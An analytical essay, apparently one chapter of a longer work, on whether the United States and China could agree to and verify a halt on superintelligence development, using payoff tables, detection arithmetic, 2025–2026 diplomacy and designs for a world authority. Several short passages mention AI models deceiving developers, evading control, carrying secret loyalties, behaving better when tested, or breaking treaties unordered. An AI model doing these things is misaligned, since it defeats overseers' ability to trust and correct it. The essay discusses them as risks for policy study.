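A treaty to halt AI development would need both the United States and China to agree, because nobody could force either of them to join. Whether they would sign depends on what each expects to gain by racing, and whether they would then comply depends largely on how likely each is to catch the other cheating.

### Racing and holding back

Suppose each country can either race to build ASI or hold back. In the two tables below, the first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second how good it is for China.

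In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers to race whatever the other does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

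In an assurance game, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each country gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A country then races only because it fears that the other will. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* to the United States and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above one half. With these payoffs, two countries that both want a halt will still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

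Which game they are in depends on whether a country would rather build ASI alone than have nobody build it. Let *c* be the probability that the builder can control its ASI, *W* the value of winning, and *D* the damage if the ASI escapes control. Building it alone is better than a halt if

cW > (1 − c)D.

If the damage would be twice as large as the prize, racing is a prisoner's dilemma only if *c*, the chance that developers can control ASI, is above two-thirds. An official who puts that chance at 90% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 50% may be in an assurance game. An official who thinks nobody could control ASI has no reason to race, even if a rival is racing, and would want to stop the rival instead.

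The two countries may also see the situation differently. If China has the preferences of the assurance game but the United States has those of the prisoner's dilemma, the United States will race, and China will race because it expects this. One confident government is enough to start a race, and even a mistaken suspicion that the other government is confident can start one.

American officials often talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

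Chinese statements sound more like the assurance game. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep control of AI. But China is behind, and a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want it stopped, whether or not it fears extinction. Xi may also have been thinking of American restrictions on chip exports.

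Promises alone don't show which game a government is playing, because in both tables each country does better if the other holds back. A government that secretly plans to race therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as one that means it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990. A government can make its promise more convincing by accepting a burden, such as letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained its unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security. Mutual interest may be enough for talks, but a halt would also need something to take the place of trust.

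### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose the two countries have signed a treaty, and one of them is considering a secret project. Let *p* be the probability that the other side detects it, *G* the gain from cheating undetected, and *L* the loss if the other side catches the cheater, both compared with keeping the agreement. The expected gain is (1 − p)G and the expected loss is pL, so the country should comply when

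pL > (1 − p)G,

which is the same as

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If a state would gain 10 from cheating undetected and lose 30 from being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, to deter it. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, as long as a state would lose much more from being caught than it would gain from succeeding.

Inspectors also have to detect a secret project before it is finished. If they have a 10% chance each month of noticing it, the chance that they have noticed it after *n* months is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 19% after two months, 27% after three and 72% after a year. A state that would cheat only if the chance of detection were below 25% would start a two-month project but not a year-long one. Faster AI progress would shorten these projects, making the same inspectors less of a deterrent.

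The loss *L* depends on whether anybody is willing to impose it, which is a serious problem for a treaty between two nuclear powers. Other governments knew that North Korea was cheating but did not want to risk a war over it. If a cheater expects only a one-in-three chance of a penalty of 30, its expected loss on getting caught is 10, and *p* has to exceed 0.5.

The gain *G* depends on the cheater's confidence, *c*, that it can control what it builds. The next table sets the prize at 50 and the damage at 100, so *G* = 50*c* − 100(1 − *c*), and it sets the penalty at 30.

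| Chance of controlling the ASI | Gain from cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 54% |
| 80% | 20 | 40% |
| About 73% | 10 | 25% |
| 70% | 5 | 14% |
| 60% | −10 | None |

All these numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar with others. Little inspection would deter a frightened government, but more would be needed if it trusted its engineers to control ASI. Progress in controlling AI could therefore make a halt harder to maintain, even if ASI were still far too dangerous to build. The decision also depends on the probability the government believes, and the people advising it may be its own developers.

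Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating later. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while mutual restraint gives it 3 every time. It gains nothing on average by cheating if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. This helps explain why rivals keep many ordinary agreements. The threat of punishment works less well for ASI, because a country that gained a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear it.

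### What governments have done since 2025

None of the steps in the table legally binds any country to limit AI.

| Step | Who would check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | No inspectors in the proposal | Any limit on how capable AI may become |
| UN scientific panel and UN dialogue on AI governance, August 2025 | The panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect anyone | Military AI |
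| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody | Any promise by a government |
| UN Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | There is nothing to check | Any decision by the council |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No independent body | A definition of an incident, and limits on development |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | Nobody | Any published rule, and limits on development |
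| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 30 November 2026 | Independent checkers, whom nobody has yet chosen | A specific limit on capability |

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China offered to host the headquarters there. The plan emphasizes cooperation on development and help for poorer countries. It would probably give those countries more access to AI and give China more influence over international standards. But the United States is unlikely to join an organization based in China, and the organization could not end the AI race without it.

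The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports annually, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's reports may only advise, but a shared scientific estimate of the danger might change what governments think they would gain or lose by cooperating. The panel would have more influence if the American government trusted it.

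In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement, AI company employees asked for international coordination. The signatories cannot commit their employers to it, let alone China. Their request is still useful evidence, because people who build these systems have more to lose from a slowdown than most of the public does.

At the Security Council briefing on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, told ambassadors about the risks of AI. The Council is one of the few international bodies whose decisions can bind every state. But the United States and China can each veto those decisions, so the Council could not impose a halt on either country.

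### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held one official round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks again, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

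Chinese experts did not expect this to lead to a treaty soon. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. The newsletter aisafetychina describes another proposal from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". It recommends narrower work, such as comparing methods for testing AI, rehearsing emergencies together, agreeing on terminology and telling each other about incidents.

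The September summit in Washington produced, at least on paper, a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, probably meaning the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Both governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

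The common terminology is of limited help because American documents use "super intelligence" for existing AI as well as for systems that surpass people at everything. They do so because Trump wants the term to replace "artificial intelligence", as he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Negotiators who wanted to ban artificial superintelligence while allowing ordinary AI would need a separate, defined term for what they were banning.

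Some people compared the incident channel with the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan adds that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a rule would probably cover a major cyberattack but might not cover a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory, although that could be a more important warning about ASI.

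A channel between the two governments also helps only if both answer it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent arrangement that draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Communication through an AI channel could easily stop in the same way when the two governments most needed it.

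### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones.

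According to China's official account, published by Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship. China's account does not mention guardrails. Their known wording comes from Trump's interviews, so it is better to treat them as a shared intention than as an agreement.

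The other understanding is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. But Bessent also described it more broadly, as a rule that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the narrower version, a human could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets, which the broader version seems to forbid. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it.

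Such a rule would be hard to verify, because software can pass control from a human to a machine without any change visible to a satellite. The rule could still reduce the risk of an unintended war. It would not slow the development of ASI, since a laboratory could comply fully while building one.

The rivalry continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he thought the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management.

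The chip restrictions make a halt more likely in one way, because the United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections. But they also widen the American lead that a halt would preserve, which gives China less reason to accept one. China has refused three-way cuts in nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

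The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. But it has no inspectors or courts, and its members normally decide by consensus, so one government can remove anything it dislikes from a text. The United States has already asked the group not to govern AI. A compact that all members signed would probably be vague, and a stricter one might attract mainly the countries that supported the September call and the Paris Declaration. The plan for independent checks is the most useful part, because it could give governments practice in letting outsiders examine AI systems before a treaty depends on such checks.

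### How far this is from a halt

By early December 2026 the United States and China had barely started on the four-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketched. They had agreed to create a channel, one part of the second stage, but had not announced a promise about AI-driven cyberattacks, exchanges of confidential reports or warnings about large training runs. They had not publicly begun to negotiate chip inspections or limits on training, which belong to the third stage.

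In April 2026 the United States and China had no official dialogue on AI, but by the end of November their presidents had discussed it at three summits. A treaty to halt AI development would still need a definition of what it forbids, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating, and the two governments have none of these. After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that even an agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be hard to achieve, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). The great powers already have decades of experience inspecting and counting those weapons. A verified halt to AI development within the next year or two therefore looks unlikely unless the two governments come to see the danger differently.

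A serious accident could lower both governments' estimates of *c*, and might turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, especially if both could see that an AI had escaped its developers' control. But the Tsinghua proposal warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by the other. An accident in one country might also persuade the other only that its rival's engineers were careless. The incident channel could be very valuable if the two sides had already agreed on what information they would share.

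Evidence from each country's own laboratories might be more persuasive than a foreign accident, because governments tend to distrust warnings from rivals. If American and Chinese testers separately found that their most capable models were evading control, each government would have reason to believe the other was frightened too. The two governments could make this easier to believe by agreeing in advance on how to run the tests.

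The United States and China might find it easier to agree to a halt if Chinese models caught up with American ones. The United States could then be less sure of winning, and a halt would no longer preserve a large American lead. But a close race could also make both governments more afraid of pausing. If the United States pulled further ahead, it might become less willing to stop.

Better verification would help whatever the governments believed, since it raises *p*. Personal diplomacy is more fragile because the talks depend heavily on two presidents who get on well, and a new administration can easily let such work lapse, as happened with the Geneva channel. A crisis over Taiwan could end the talks sooner. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States had to do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid a major setback in relations.

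Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of an incident or a Chinese statement confirming Bessent's account of the military understanding would be a modest step forward. An agreement to tell each other about large training runs would be a much bigger step, because it would be the first to cover how the two countries develop AI.

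## Rules that could limit both dangers

If the United States and China agreed to halt AI development, they would have to decide how long the halt should last, who could end it, and how to stop the enforcers from abusing their powers. A halt that is easy to end may not last long enough to be useful, but one that nobody can end could become the tyranny its opponents fear. Most proposed rules reduce one of these dangers but increase the other, though a few could reduce both.

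### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wants humanity to keep its options open, but he expects the ideologies with the greatest military power to suppress the rest if nobody intervenes. People may therefore have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, in a passage quoted in Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

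National constitutions work in a similar way. Voters can replace a government every few years because the government cannot easily abolish elections, so one entrenched rule keeps many other things open to change. But founders can also entrench bad rules. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

Permanent rules may also conflict with one another. MacAskill favours fairly free migration, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He also wants to prevent any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the others, perhaps by limiting the population of each country. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum post, objects that the United States and its closest allies may already be that powerful. If so, they might have to stop immigration immediately, and migration would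 no longer show where people prefer to live.

Hanson has a more basic objection. He thinks any body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock in a set of values, probably much sooner than competition would. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. An institution that stopped any state from dominating the world, and did not dominate the world itself, would answer both objections.

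### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason to want such an institution. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. Ord suggests it might last "centuries (or more)", according to the forum's *Long reflection* entry. MacAskill has mentioned 10,000 years and even a million, with "as little locked in as possible", in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020).

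*What is existential security* quotes Ord's arithmetic. If the risk stays at 1% per century, humanity will last another 100 centuries on average. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never having a catastrophe is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%.

Safeguards therefore have to last and keep improving. A 20-year halt to AI development would give little security by this standard unless people used the time to make ASI safe or to replace the halt with a better safeguard.

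Ord counts a dystopia from which humanity cannot recover as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction. So a world authority that cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 10 would make humanity less secure by his definition.

Hanson thinks the long reflection would need a world government. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. People would get used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that humanity might need a world government before it is safe enough to reflect, even though whether to have one is the kind of decision the reflection is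 meant for.

A halt to ASI would require much less than this, because it would stop one technology while politics, culture and most science continued to change. But here too, a small group might be able to prevent the halt from ending.

### How many votes an authority should need

Suppose that five members govern a world authority, and that each has an independent 10% chance of capture over some period. If three votes are enough to act, captured members control the authority with probability

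10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If all five must agree, the probability is only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a single captured member can then block any decision, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the risks are independent. For example, all five governments might buy AI from the same company, and a secret loyalty in its models could give one person control of all five. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something captures all five at once. If each government's total risk is still 10%, its chance of capture when that doesn't happen is about 8.2%.

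| Votes needed to act | Captured members can act (independent) | Captured members can block (independent) | Captured members can act (2% shared risk) | Captured members can block (2% shared risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 2.0% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 2.0% | 36% |

When the shared risk is included, requiring unanimity instead of a majority reduces the chance of a takeover only from 2.5% to 2.0%, and it still leaves a 36% chance that a captured member can block every decision. Members would do better to reduce the shared risk, for example by using AI from different developers and auditing one another's systems.

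Weighted votes make capture easier. If one member has 52% of the votes, as the United States would in Forethought's plan, whoever captures that member controls every decision that needs a simple majority. The chance of this is 10%, nearly twelve times as high as with equal votes. Forethought also admits that weights fixed in advance could become very disproportionate as populations change. But the most powerful countries might refuse to join on equal terms.

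How much harm a veto does depends on what happens when members disagree. A captured member can use a veto to protect its own secret project if the council has to approve each inspection, but not if inspections go ahead by default, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members could therefore set different thresholds for different decisions. For example, one member could be enough to demand an inspection and three to keep the halt in force, while giving the authority any new power could require all five. If the members' risks of capture are independent, captured members would then have a 0.9% chance of being able to end the halt and a 0.001% chance of being able to expand the authority's powers, and no single threshold would make both chances this low.

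This works less well for military action. A low threshold makes it easier to start an unjustified war, while a high one protects violators.

### Time limits and the right to leave

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. A sunset clause does this by ending an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. Opponents of a bad authority then only have to refuse to renew it, rather than organize to abolish it.

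But good agreements can lapse too, as New START did. If a halt has a 90% chance of renewal each time, its chance of being renewed ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A known end date may also weaken cooperation before it arrives. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, countries cooperate because they fear punishment later. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so each country expects the other to race then. Holding back in the round before therefore gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments are less predictable, but they might well stockpile chips as the date approached. The problem is much smaller in an assurance game, because each country would still rather hold back if the other did.

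It may be better to put the time limits on the enforcers. The ban would continue until members repealed it, but officials' terms, emergency powers and permission to use force would expire. If members didn't renew those powers, the ban would be weaker but still exist, and national intelligence agencies could keep looking for violations.

A right of withdrawal protects members more directly. If someone captured the authority, states could leave and take their money, troops and territory with them, and officials who knew this would have a reason to behave. However, the same right weakens a halt on ASI, because a state that wants to build ASI can also leave and probably has the strongest motive to do so. Once it has gone, the others may start racing too.

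Slowing withdrawal is a compromise, and special chips might help enforce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a tamper-proof enclosure in each AI chip, with an extra processor that checks how people use the chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chips would accept new rules only if all or most participating states had signed them cryptographically. A state with its own chip industry could still leave by making ordinary AI chips again, but the others would have time to react.

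*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would remain in use for years with few or no such guarantees. A state that had kept enough of them could therefore leave much faster. The voting problem also affects the chips themselves, because the same signatures would approve updates to the software that enforces the rules. Under a unanimity rule, one captured member could prevent the others from fixing a security flaw.

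A slow exit also gives less protection against tyranny, because the departing state has to survive the waiting period. A treaty could instead let a state leave the authority immediately but remain bound by the ban, with inspectors from other states checking that it complies. This would free the state from a corrupt council, but it would still have to obey the ban even if it came to see the ban as a mistake.

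### States that restrain one another

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney developed the most relevant theory of how to do without a central ruler. International relations scholars usually contrast anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy, in which one does. Deudney adds "negarchy", in which states restrain one another and so are neither independent nor under a ruler.

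In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) imagines a world government without a world state. It would consist of "increasingly authoritative mutual restraints", while countries reduced their nuclear forces and made them slower to use. The interviewer gives an example from a book in which a global agency holds part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons. Neither the agency nor the country that owned a missile could launch it without the other's agreement. An AI treaty could divide the keys to large data centres in the same way.

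Deudney also argues that a world government would not need an ordinary state's army, since it would have no foreign enemies. Caplan was worried by this same lack of foreign rivals. Deudney's version is safer than the one Caplan feared only if the member states keep enough power to resist it.

His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states had their own militias and the federal army was small. This mutual restraint worked for decades, but it also protected the terrible injustice of slavery throughout. The founders never settled whether a state could secede, and when eleven tried, the result was a civil war.

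Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, objects that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach the arrangement he proposes without too much violence or hierarchy. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that the scheme would amount to American dominance and that illiberal nuclear powers would reject it, as Stalin did in 1946. Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could solve the problem permanently, because anything weaker might eventually have to fight a nuclear power. But he adds that states will not accept a world state that one of them effectively runs. If he is right about both proposals, neither Deudney's scheme nor a world state is achievable at present.

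An AI treaty might suffer less from American dominance than the 1946 plan did, since China already has advanced AI and would presumably insist on an equal veto. Deudney's scheme has a more serious weakness when applied to ASI. He assumes that nuclear weapons have made great powers easy to destroy but very hard to conquer. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to conquer the rest, and would then have no reason to accept restraints.

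### Dividing the authority's powers

A charter can limit an authority to a short list of tasks, such as inspecting data centres. A short list makes it clear when the authority first exceeds its mandate, so courts and members can object right away. The limit fails if officials can interpret the list themselves, particularly if they can also keep their evidence secret. The mandate would also be harder for the authority to ignore if it had no taxes or police of its own.

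Making rules, inspecting and using force could each be the job of a separate body. If each body has an independent 10% chance of capture, and abuse requires capturing all three, the risk of abuse is 0.1³, or 0.1%. There is about a 27% chance that at least one is captured and can obstruct the others. Both figures hold only if the armed body respects the other two. If it can ignore them, the risk of abuse is 10%, even if the charter forbids this. Leaving force divided among national armies would therefore do more good than separating the three bodies.

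Inspectors from rival states may be more willing than international officials to report violations, because their governments benefit from exposing them, while an official's career may depend on the authority. Rival inspectors could also check the authority's own computers, which would be especially important if the ban applied to the enforcers too. However, they might spy or make false accusations, and they wouldn't help if their governments conspired. For example, if the United States and China secretly agreed to build ASI together, neither country's inspectors would have a reason to report it, so inspection teams should include people from countries that would be left out.

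### AI systems built to obey a treaty

Human soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and developers might be able to build AI systems that do the same. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss AI agents that follow their users' instructions but refuse to break the law. Such agents would refuse a president's illegal order to cancel an election.

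*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states. Before acting, a government's AI agent would identify and interpret the treaty provisions that its plan might breach. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if it was higher than the treaty allowed. Such agents could decline to help train a forbidden model or attack another member. If rivals could verify that a government used only these agents, they would need fewer intrusive inspections. Using only these agents would also prevent AI "henchmen" from deciding, without orders, to break a treaty for their government's benefit.

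Knowing whether an AI agent follows a treaty may be harder than getting it to interpret one. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition. The arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. But the reasoning a model writes out may differ from how it reached its decision, and models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test. Each government would also have to prove that it had not secretly switched to an unrestricted version. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) also questions whether developers can make legal compliance last.

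The law itself may be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when an AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Worse, a ruler who controls the legislature can make oppression legal, and law-following AI would then enforce it. A treaty is safer in this respect because no government can rewrite it alone. But if every army's AI obeyed a flawed treaty, the flaw would be extremely hard to correct.

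### Who could resist a captured authority

The rules above are useful only if somebody can make a captured authority obey them.

| Device | How a captured authority could evade it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Stay in power after the date | States that can withhold money, troops and chips |
| Right of withdrawal | Treat a departing member as a rebel | That member and its allies |
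| Narrow mandate | Reinterpret its task | Courts, if somebody with force will back them |
| Separate bodies | Use the armed body against the others | National armies |
| Rival inspectors | Expel them or hide evidence | Their own governments |
| Votes and vetoes | Ignore the result | Members that hold part of its keys or forces |
| Treaty-following AI | Retrain or replace it | States that can inspect its systems |

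Everyone in the last column has some power that the authority does not control. States in a treaty regime keep such power because they keep their armies. A world government with a monopoly of force would follow these rules only if it chose to. The rules therefore make treaties much safer but offer little protection against the kind of world government Einstein wanted.

Outsiders strong enough to resist a tyrant may also be strong enough to resist a halt, but the two require different amounts of force. Suppose military strength totals 100 units, of which the authority has 15 and five states have 17 each. A state that breaks the ban has 17 units against the other 83. Somebody who captures the authority has 15 against 85, and capturing one member as well brings that to only 32 against 68. In this case, members could defeat both a violator and a tyrant, so good design would escape the trade-off.

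The actual world is less favourable. If one country had 60 units, the others could not enforce a ban on it or protect themselves if it captured the authority. Adding up strength also means little between nuclear powers, because a country that would lose a war could still destroy its enemies' cities. Whoever built an ASI they could control might soon have more power than all the others combined, so the members would have to stop the project before it succeeded.
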